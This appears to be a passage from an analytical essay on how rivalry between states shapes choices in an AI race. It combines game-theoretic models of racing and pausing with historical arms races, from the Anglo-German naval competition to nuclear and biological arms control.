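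### Time to respond

Governments can revise their AI policies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats once. This threat would fail in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, because both countries would cheat in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. It can work here because nobody knows which round will be the last.

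The threat makes a large difference to the hostile case, where *B* is 2. A country that cheats has better odds for only one round. Its rival then races too, and both face the danger *c* whenever AGI arrives. If the countries' ordinary profits from AI are the same whatever they choose, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving within the round is below 62.5%. That threshold is *c* divided by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 1/1.6. A round lasts as long as the rival needs to notice the cheating and respond. If that takes three months, two countries can hold back until AGI is very close, even though they would certainly race if they could choose only once.

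Profits may differ, which makes cheating more tempting if racing alone brings in much more money in the meantime, and strengthens the threat of a mutual race if such a race lowers both countries' returns. But hostility weakens restraint most when detection is slow. *B* falls as relations worsen, while how long a round lasts depends on inspectors, satellites and spies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly gives the first country to break an agreement close to an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival finds out quickly, and perhaps a much better chance if it can build a lead first.

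### The price of catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models two countries that each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Unlike in the RAND game, a large enough potential catastrophe can deter a country from racing even when its rival races. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe. The AI is safe if the winner paused, but there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. *W* partly reflects hostility, along with how much of the technology reaches the loser and how quickly victory brings military power.

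When two equally capable countries have both paused, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one secretly decides to race, its chance rises to 82%, assuming that technological uncertainty, which determines how much extra speed affects the result, is 0.1. It gains about 32 percentage points, each worth *W*, but accepts a 12% chance (15% of 82%) of causing a catastrophe, in which it would lose *C* and the prize of 1 it would otherwise have won. The pause is stable if the danger outweighs the gain.

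The appendix gives the exact condition. For equally capable countries, with a safety level *s* of 0.85 and uncertainty *σ* of 0.1, it is:

*C* > [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)] × 0.5 − 1

The exponent is −0.15/0.1, or −1.5, which makes the second bracket 0.777. The right-hand side is therefore (*W*/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.59*W* − 1. The pause is stable only if *C* exceeds about 1.59 when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), or about 0.81 when *W* is 0.7.

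Suppose both governments assign catastrophe a loss of 1.2. With *W* at 0.7, a country gets 0.65 from a mutual pause and 0.60 from racing alone, so it keeps to the pause. But if *W* rises to 1, the pause yields 0.50 and racing alone yields 0.55, so the country breaks the pause. To the extent that the higher *W* comes from hostility, hostility has removed the option of a mutual pause. Even with *W* at 0.7, pausing requires trust, because a mutual race is also stable. A government would need to be about 73% sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself.

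Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", which differ in what each country does when it responds sensibly to the other.

| World | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe for equal rivals with *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Between 1.59 and about 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur between equals |

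The boundary at 8.9 comes from the corresponding condition for pausing while a rival races, which is roughly *C* > 9.86*W* − 1. When *W* is 0.7, the boundary falls to about 5.9. Between equals, less hostility therefore lowers both the cost of catastrophe above which a mutual pause can last and the cost above which a pause is the only stable outcome.

The effect of hostility depends on how much worse leaders consider catastrophe than defeat. When *W* is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.2 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is only slightly worse than going from victory to defeat. If a government thinks going from defeat to human extinction is ten times as bad as going from victory to defeat, *C* is 10, and it will pause even if its rival does not. Hostility removes the option to pause only when leaders fear each other nearly as much as they fear losing control of AI, or think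 the risk is much lower than 15%. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, and summits such as the one at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is evidence of concern, but none of it involved a government giving up a military advantage.

With *W* still at 1, doubling uncertainty to 0.2 also lowers the threshold for a stable pause from 1.59 to 0.76, a slightly larger drop than cutting *W* to 0.7 would produce. A government that doubts it would win a race has less reason to risk one.

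### What a lead does to both countries

The same equations can be used to test the claim that a lead lets a country be careful. Let *C* be 2 and *W* be 1, so that two equal countries could keep to a mutual pause. If one of them has a lead of 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. That country will pause even if its rival races, because it would still win 62% of the time and would avoid adding to the danger.

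Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right in this case that a lead lets the leader slow down, but it also prompts the laggard to race. The laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, and racing raises this to 38%. The laggard is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is unlikely to win. The lead has therefore created one option, a pause by the leader alone, and removed another, a pause by both. An even larger lead would not persuade the laggard to pause.

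This counts against Anthropic's expectation that talks will go best when the United States is far ahead, at least if Chinese leaders expect to lose everything if defeated. If *W* falls to 0.5, the laggard pauses too. An American government with a long lead might therefore gain more by convincing China that defeat would be tolerable than by extending its lead. It would still have to make its promises believable, as with Aschenbrenner's proposed deal.

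### Enmity and information

Governments can also choose to be somewhat careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level.

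Their measure of hostility is "enmity", *e*. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. For two teams with *µ* at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

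| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Enmity makes disaster more likely in every row. In the top row, full safety is stable at an enmity of 0.5, and the teams gradually give it up as enmity rises above that level. More competitors can have a similar effect. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and still 60% at 0.5.

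More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows its lead is small has to cut corners to keep it, but without that knowledge it has no particular reason to think the race is close. This complicates Kreps's expectation that openness calms a race, and the case for having rivals inspect each other's laboratories.

By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress for a while, because one can build a lasting lead before the other finds out. The paper models two firms that can change speed at any moment, and Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. This finding is compatible with that of *Racing to the Precipice*, because the teams in that model choose only once. Learning about a rival tempts them to cut corners,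 but they have no later chance to punish it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. Inspections would therefore help most if they established whether a country was keeping its promise while revealing as little as possible about how close the race was.

### Hostility that makes restraint easier

Some forms of rivalry do not work against restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. "Pacing" means the firms advance only as fast as safety research does.

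Suppose that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and that the risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. Pacing is then possible if the risk is at least 0.5(*α* − *β*), and permanent racing is possible if the risk is no more than 0.5*α*. Let *α* be 2 and the risk be 0.6. If *β* is 0.5, pacing requires a risk of at least 0.75, so the firms race. If *β* is 1, pacing requires a risk of only 0.5, so the firms can pace. The greater harm that each firm's progress does to the other has therefore created an option. When both firms race, each one's gains undo more of the other's, so they gain less for the same risk of disaster.

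*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a simpler version of this effect, although it presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. An extra unit of capability therefore adds one unit of security whatever the coefficient is, so rivalry does not strengthen a country's reason to race. But if both countries add a unit, each gains only 1 minus the coefficient, so at a coefficient of 1 both have spent money and taken risks without becoming more secure.

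Hostility therefore makes restraint harder if it makes coming second much worse than coming first, as in the RAND game, and easier if it mainly makes a mutual race more wasteful. The first effect is probably stronger if AGI brings a decisive advantage, and the second is more plausible if the rivals are likely to stay close in capability.

Distrust is more consistently harmful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each suspect the other may never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race for ever, and both outcomes are stable. When it is high, two sensible firms very rarely race for ever. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each firm can wait to see the other stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

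### Adding sabotage

In the model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other. They would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose sabotage, and having this option leaves them worse off. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage will keep both countries from bidding for dominance.

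Root finds that repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs all make the competition less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' game, repeated play has the opposite effect. A likely explanation for the difference is that the threat of later punishment means little to a country that could disable its rival first. When Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to other states, cooperation to stop that spread may become possible.

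### What the models assume

All of the games between countries treat a government as a single person who can command an entire AI industry. A pause that is stable between two such governments could still fail if American companies raced each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and merging firms can help in some circumstances. Roussel and colleagues add that a president facing an election every four years may sacrifice the country's long-term interest. In these cases domestic politics would have removed the option, even if officials blamed China.

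The RAND and moratorium games also assume that both sides agree on the payoffs. If, in the friendlier RAND example with *B* at 6, Washington puts the harm from a disaster at 1 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, the gain of 0.8 from racing alone is enough to tempt Beijing but not Washington. Restraint then fails even though Washington is willing. Conversely, two governments that overestimate the danger could keep to a pause that they would break if they were better informed.

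Real people may not weigh dangers in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

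In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one, and tended to do so when they were falling behind. This looks more like Richardson's reaction term than a comparison of payoffs. If governments behave similarly, warnings about catastrophe may restrain them less than the moratorium model implies, and seeing a rival hold back may restrain them more. But the researchers had not predicted these patterns. An unsafe choice in the experiment also endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment is weak evidence about a disaster that would harm both sides.

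Hostility does not grow during the race in any of these models. If it did, as in Jervis's spiral, a race could lower *B* or raise *W* until a pause that was stable at the beginning became unstable. The models may therefore understate how much rivalry narrows choices over several years. They may also understate what a modest agreement could do, since two countries that kept to one might become less hostile, making a larger agreement stable.

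Finally, the RAND and moratorium games end when one country reaches AGI or superintelligence. If the benefits instead arrive in many small steps, no single step offers a large prize for coming first, and the countries have more chances to respond to each other. Both of these favour restraint. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might also go on to build its own superintelligence, so a winner that had been careful could still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. Winning would then be worth less than the games assume. The games also include only countries that are competing in the race, which leaves out countries like the Netherlands, which has to decide whether to sell chip-making machines to China.

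## What earlier arms races did to the choices of those in them

In earlier arms races, unlike in the models, hostility rose and fell, admirals defied chancellors, and governments misjudged what their rivals were building. Historians can also see some things the participants could not, including policies that were still open after leaders had stopped considering them.

### Britain and Germany at sea

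In the 1890s Germany had a very strong army and a modest fleet. It could have remained mainly a land power, or built cruisers to raid merchant ships. Instead Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the naval office in 1897, persuaded the Kaiser and parliament to build a fleet of battleships. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Tirpitz wanted two large German warships for every three British ones. He expected Britain to treat Germany as an equal rather than risk a battle with such a fleet. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), Tirpitz calculated that the Royal Navy would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones, and he thought Britain could neither pay for nor crew that many.

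Britain had choices too. In December 1907 the Admiralty was ready to slow down and start only one dreadnought (the new type of large battleship) and one armoured cruiser the following year. This suited the Liberal government, which wanted money for social programmes. Then a German law of 1908 raised Germany's building rate from three large ships a year to four. That autumn Britain's naval attaché warned of an additional German battleship. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for a 1909 contract early to avoid laying off workers. In the "navy scare" that followed, the Admiralty asked for at least six dreadnoughts and the Conservative opposition demanded eight. The Cabinet settled on four at once and four more if necessary, and Britain built all eight.

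A small building programme was feasible in 1907, but by 1909 the government could not have kept to one, mainly because of German shipbuilding and partly because of a false report. But the rivalry also helped to open the option of raising taxes on the rich. The Liberals did this in their "People's Budget", which paid for both the ships and social reform. The House of Lords rejected the budget and accepted it only after an election.

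In Germany the pressure to keep building came increasingly from inside the country. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Bönker writes that clear-headed observers on both sides recognised almost at once that Britain had won. Germany could have accepted second place, since its fleet was already failing to win concessions. Tirpitz objected that the country had invested too much to stop, and that nobody could predict how the parties that supported the fleet would react. Shipbuilders, navy leagues and newspapers in both countries had also come to depend on the race.

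The naval competition between Britain and Germany was clearly an arms race from about 1908, but it is much less clear that it was one in 1900. Some historians doubt that Britain was responding to Germany at all. They argue that the Admiralty worried more about French and Russian cruisers, and used the German fleet as an excuse to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann replies that Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905, and that Britain ordered 32 dreadnought battleships and stationed them all facing Germany. Bönker writes that German building became a primary concern in British naval decisions in the years after 1906. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in 1911, based the number of British battleships directly on German construction.

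### Did the race tie Britain to one side?

Before its naval race with Germany, Britain avoided alliances with the European powers. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told Queen Victoria in 1896 that isolation was less dangerous than "being dragged into wars which do not concern us". By 1907 Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, its two oldest rivals, and in 1914 it went to war on their side. If the German fleet caused this change, the naval race took away Britain's freedom to remain isolated from the other European powers.

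The dates make that doubtful, because Britain reached its agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, before the German law of 1908 and the scare. Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent*, contrasts the older view that the German fleet forced Britain's hand with the work of Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, who think Britain made the agreements chiefly to protect its empire. Russia could threaten India by land, where battleships were of no use. Rose thinks British leaders saw the imperial and European dangers as parts of one problem and made real choices in dealing with it. Salisbury had warned in 1901 that "a real sympathy" between Russia and England would leave the other great powers in a very inferior position, but his successors still took that course.

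The German fleet may still have contributed, since British naval intelligence was assessing the German threat from the start of the century. Its effect is easier to see later, when it made the agreements harder to loosen. Britain brought ships home from the Mediterranean to face Germany in the North Sea, while France moved its battleships to the Mediterranean. In 1912, Britain accepted responsibility for France's Atlantic coast. On 2 August 1914, before German troops had entered Belgium, the Cabinet promised to protect the French coast from the German fleet. Britain had never signed an alliance with France, but the placement of its ships made neutrality much more awkward.

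Even this bond was less firm than it looks in hindsight. *Détente 1914* (Otte, 2013) argues that Britain's relations with Germany depended on its relations with Russia. As Russian power revived after 1912, officials in London and Berlin tried to improve relations between their countries. The foreign secretary's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, planned a secret visit to Germany for the summer of 1914, but war broke out before he could go.

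### The bargain that failed and the easing that followed

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an end to the naval race. Britain wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding, while Germany wanted British support for new colonies and a promise of neutrality in any European war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later asked for neutrality only in wars where Germany was not the aggressor. In March the British Cabinet agreed on wording that came closer to a promise of neutrality than any it offered later, but Bethmann Hollweg rejected it as worthless for his purpose. Meanwhile, the Admiralty had read the draft of Germany's next naval law that Haldane had brought home and found it far more ambitious than expected.

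Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of success, partly because Tirpitz could block any agreement that his own chancellor wanted. Fear of cheating, which is central to the models, mattered less than what a deal would have required of Britain. Britain was comfortably ahead and saw little reason to give up its freedom to help France in exchange for security it already had. This is only one case, but it does little to suggest that a country with a long lead will be more willing to make a deal.

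The rivalry then eased without a treaty. In 1911 France and Germany came close to war over Morocco, and the crisis persuaded German leaders that a stronger army would serve them better than a stronger fleet. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, dates Germany's switch of priority to the winter of 1911–12. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, called the crisis the most unfortunate event in Anglo-German relations. Seligmann (2024), in *Britannia Victorious*, recounts that the British naval attaché in Berlin soon sent home several reports that Tirpitz and the "Large Navy Party" were losing influence, which he attributed to Britain's evident determination to stay ahead. By June 1914 Britain and Germany had negotiated a convention on German railway-building in the Ottoman Empire and were discussing the future of Portugal's colonies.

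### Three races on land

Germany moved money from its navy into a more dangerous competition between armies. Stevenson traces the sequence from 1910, when Russia reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. Germany passed laws to enlarge its own army in 1912 and 1913, France lengthened military service from two years to three, and in July 1914 Russia's parliament gave final approval to a large army expansion. Military spending by Europe's six great powers rose by about 50% between 1908 and 1913.

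In 1914 the German generals thought Germany was ahead but would lose its lead, so Berlin saw waiting as a slow defeat. French reforms would take effect by 1916, and by 1917 or 1918 new railways would carry Russian troops to the front up to 30% faster. Germany could not easily respond, because it had paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes.

Stevenson stresses, however, that German leaders did not have to go to war. As late as the spring of 1914 they were considering new railways, fortresses and larger call-ups as ways to keep their advantage. He calls the land race a necessary precondition for the war but far from a sufficient explanation. Bönker denies that the naval race caused the decision to go to war, while Eric Brose, in 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, gives it a direct role.

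Two earlier races help separate the effects of arms from those of politics. Prussia and France armed against each other from 1866. In July 1870 generals in both countries advised that the moment was favourable for war, which followed within days. From 1887 to 1893 France, Germany and Austria-Hungary passed similar army laws amid similar crises, and Russia also enlarged its standing army. The elder Moltke, head of the German General Staff, urged a preventive attack on Russia. Chancellor Bismarck refused, with the emperor's support, and argued that rearmament could keep the peace. The race ended without a war, with the powers more heavily armed. A few years later Germany felt secure enough on land to barely enlarge its army while it built its fleet.

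The 1880s were different because new French fortresses had made a quick German victory unlikely, the crises had no lasting sequels, and a civilian who could overrule the soldiers did so. The fortresses fit Jervis's argument that strong defences calm a race. From the three cases, Stevenson suggests that the worst moment comes when one side is about to overtake the other, and mentions China's narrowing of the gap with the United States as a possible modern example. If so, the size of the gap would matter less than whether the leading state expects to be overtaken.

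### The bomb and the superbomb

After 1945 governments briefly considered avoiding a nuclear arms race. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 leading figures took seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946 would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. But the United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have kept its weapons until the system was running, and the Soviet Union would have had no veto over punishments. Moscow proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs, then work out controls.

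Hatz lists the growing hostility of the Cold War among the reasons the plan lost support, along with worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring in American politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. International control may therefore never have been feasible, in which case the arms race did not take that option away.

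After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to build it. Inspectors would not have been essential, because instruments outside the Soviet Union could probably have detected a test. President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could make the weapon. They said yes, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead.

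Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. A mutual pledge might well have failed, but Truman could have continued research and delayed a test until the Soviet Union broke the pledge. The United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union about five, so the United States could have safely fallen behind for a while. Officials passed up a similar chance in 1952, when a panel of advisers proposed postponing the first American test to explore a ban on testing. The United States exploded its device that November, and the Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb three years later. Nobody asked the Soviet government to make a pledge, so it is unknown whether it would have kept one.

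### A gap that was not there

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Some American intelligence estimates projected that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

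Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap by showing that the United States was well ahead. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. If fear of the gap had been the only reason to build, the government could then have slowed down. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the air force had wanted more.

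Better information corrected the belief but did not fully restore the option, because contracts, military plans and a campaign promise were already in place. Khrushchev's bluff, meant to hide how far behind the Soviet Union was, had helped to produce American superiority. After its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union, still far behind in missiles, began a large build-up, and by the end of the decade it was overtaking the United States in land-based launchers.

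### Agreements between enemies

Some options opened while the two countries were still deeply hostile. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban crisis, they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis had shown both leaders how badly a race could end. In the terms of the moratorium model, it raised the perceived harm from a catastrophe. The treaty was also easy to check from a distance. A ban on underground tests would have been harder to check, because an explosion can resemble an earthquake. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so they continued testing underground.

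In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to restrict anti-missile defences because he could not see why anyone would object to a weapon that protects people. In 1972 his government accepted the idea in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement from the SALT I negotiations, signed the same day, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. President Nixon signed both in Moscow less than three weeks after he had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

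Relations had improved somewhat, but other changes mattered at least as much. The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, so a freeze no longer locked in an American lead. Defences looked expensive and easy to overwhelm. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and the ABM Treaty forbade interfering with this. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting proliferation. Hostility had not prevented these agreements, but they were reversible. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

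The negotiators missed an arguably larger opportunity to ban missiles that could each carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. The United States first tested such missiles in 1968. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them, so the best time for a ban was before testing was complete. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution that urged the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend these programmes. At the talks that spring, American negotiators offered a ban on tests and deployment but required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet side offered to ban production and deployment but not tests, which would have let it catch up. The United States deployed the missiles in June.

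American officials had justified putting multiple warheads on each missile as a way to get through Soviet anti-missile defences. The ABM Treaty of 1972 removed most of that justification, but the United States kept the warheads because it was ahead and did not want to give up its lead. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the arms talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to remove them from land-based missiles, but that treaty never came into force.

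### A ban that one side broke

When states accept restraint without any way to check it, one of them can cheat in secret, as happened with biological weapons. In 1969 Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing or keeping such weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

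The Soviet violation of the ban on biological weapons strongly supports those who expect China to sign an AI agreement and cheat. It also shows that a state can hold back while its rival cheats. American officials suspected a violation from about 1980 and accused Moscow in public, but they did not restart their own offensive programme. In Jervis's terms, holding back did the United States little harm, because germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The American decision did not produce trust, however. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

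The precedent therefore helps the case for an AI treaty only if a country can tolerate some cheating. That is more likely to be true of a ban on a particular military use of AI than of a ban on superintelligence.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Individual cases can support almost any view, so political scientists have also studied large sets of disputes. Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre applied to AI, published the best-known of these studies in 1979. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 using 86 disputes up to 1970 and reached a very different conclusion.

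| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Disputes without an arms race | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Much of the difference between Wallace's and Diehl's results comes from how they counted wars and arms races. Wallace treated each pair of countries that entered a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his wars. Diehl combined pairs that belonged to the same dispute. He also required both countries to have raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years, whereas under Wallace's index a pair could qualify as an arms race when only one country was arming quickly. With so few cases left, Diehl's gap between 25% and 14% could easily be due to chance.

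Susan Sample tried to settle the dispute in 1997 with data on major powers up to 1993. She found that, after allowing for other factors, military build-ups made escalation more likely before the Second World War but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason, since they made war between major powers far more destructive. Kempkey and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from the later record. They argue that Cold War proxy conflicts never grew into a superpower war because leaders managed a continuously high risk, sometimes only barely.

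All three studies begin with disputes and so miss any arms race that prevented a dispute from starting. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Diehl and Michael Findley reported in 2011 that arms races were linked to war mainly when a rivalry had lasted a long time.

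All such work is hard to interpret because hostility may produce both the arms and the war. Suppose that 40 of 100 disputes are bitter and 60 are mild, and that half of the bitter ones and none of the mild ones end in war, whether or not an arms race comes first. An arms race precedes 30 of the bitter disputes and 6 of the mild ones. Of the 36 disputes that follow an arms race, 15 (42%) end in war, compared with 5 of the other 64 (8%). Arms races look very dangerous in these figures, although they caused none of the wars. Causation can also run the other way, because governments that expect a war prepare for it.

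Studying rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, since some rivalries are more bitter than others and the bitterness changes over time. The statistics also measure choice only indirectly. The naval race restricted what British and German governments could do for years before 1914. The missile gap committed both superpowers to weapons they might not otherwise have built, but a count of wars would miss it because no war between them followed.

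### What carries over to AI

The nuclear race is the dominant comparison in discussions of AI, though the two technologies differ in obvious ways. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful if people do not treat it as a template, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, draws attention to policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed, that there was only one early nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently.

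The lesson of the Baruch plan's failure applies to AI better than most, because it depends more on politics than on physics. A rival that is behind will probably reject an agreement that keeps it there. Chinese leaders would see an American proposal to freeze AI at its present level much as Soviet leaders saw Baruch's plan. SALT I suggests that agreement becomes easier as the gap closes, but the land arms races Stevenson studied suggest that this is also when the leading state is most tempted to act. Both can be true if the outcome depends on whether the leading state thinks it could survive being overtaken. In 1972 the United States had nuclear forces that could retaliate after any attack, while German leaders in 1914 expected no comparable safety in the future.

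Hatz reports Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies had penetrated even Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project, leaving its developers little time at the end to work on safety. This weakens the case for racing first and using the lead to work on safety later.

The methods used to verify nuclear arms agreements only partly apply to AI. The missile agreements worked because satellites could count silos. Hatz cites research by Mauricio Baker, who thinks that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. And once somebody has released a trained model, others can copy it at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a warhead.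 Missiles with multiple warheads are probably the closest parallel, because the extra warheads were invisible from outside and easiest to control before anyone had finished testing them.

An agreement on AI would also need the consent of private companies, which build the most advanced systems and sell them to the public, whereas governments owned the bombs. A government that gives up a model may lose income, medicines and scientific discoveries, while giving up a missile meant losing little else. Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, but there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. The test ban of 1963 suggests that even when rivals have long known about a danger, they may need a severe fright before they act on it.

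The nuclear powers had time to negotiate. The test ban came 18 years after the first bomb and SALT I came 27 years after it, and the weapons generally changed slowly enough in between for negotiators to know what they were limiting. But multiple warheads went from first test to deployment in under two years, and negotiators did not keep up. New AI models appear every few months, which may leave negotiators even less time.

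## How much the first country to reach advanced AI would gain

The four views of the AI competition differ most over the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first country to reach a decisive AI capability would be than the second. If the winner could dominate everyone else for good, even a government that dislikes racing may feel it has to race. If the runner-up would reach the same capability some months later and still be safe, a government can wait or negotiate. In one example from the moratorium model, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 made a mutual pause stable.

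### From a short lead to a lasting one

Anyone who expects a decisive gain has to explain how a lead of a few months could become permanent. The usual explanation is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the speed-up could extend to designing and making chips. Once an AI can do a researcher's work, a company can also run as many copies as its chips allow. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of current progress.

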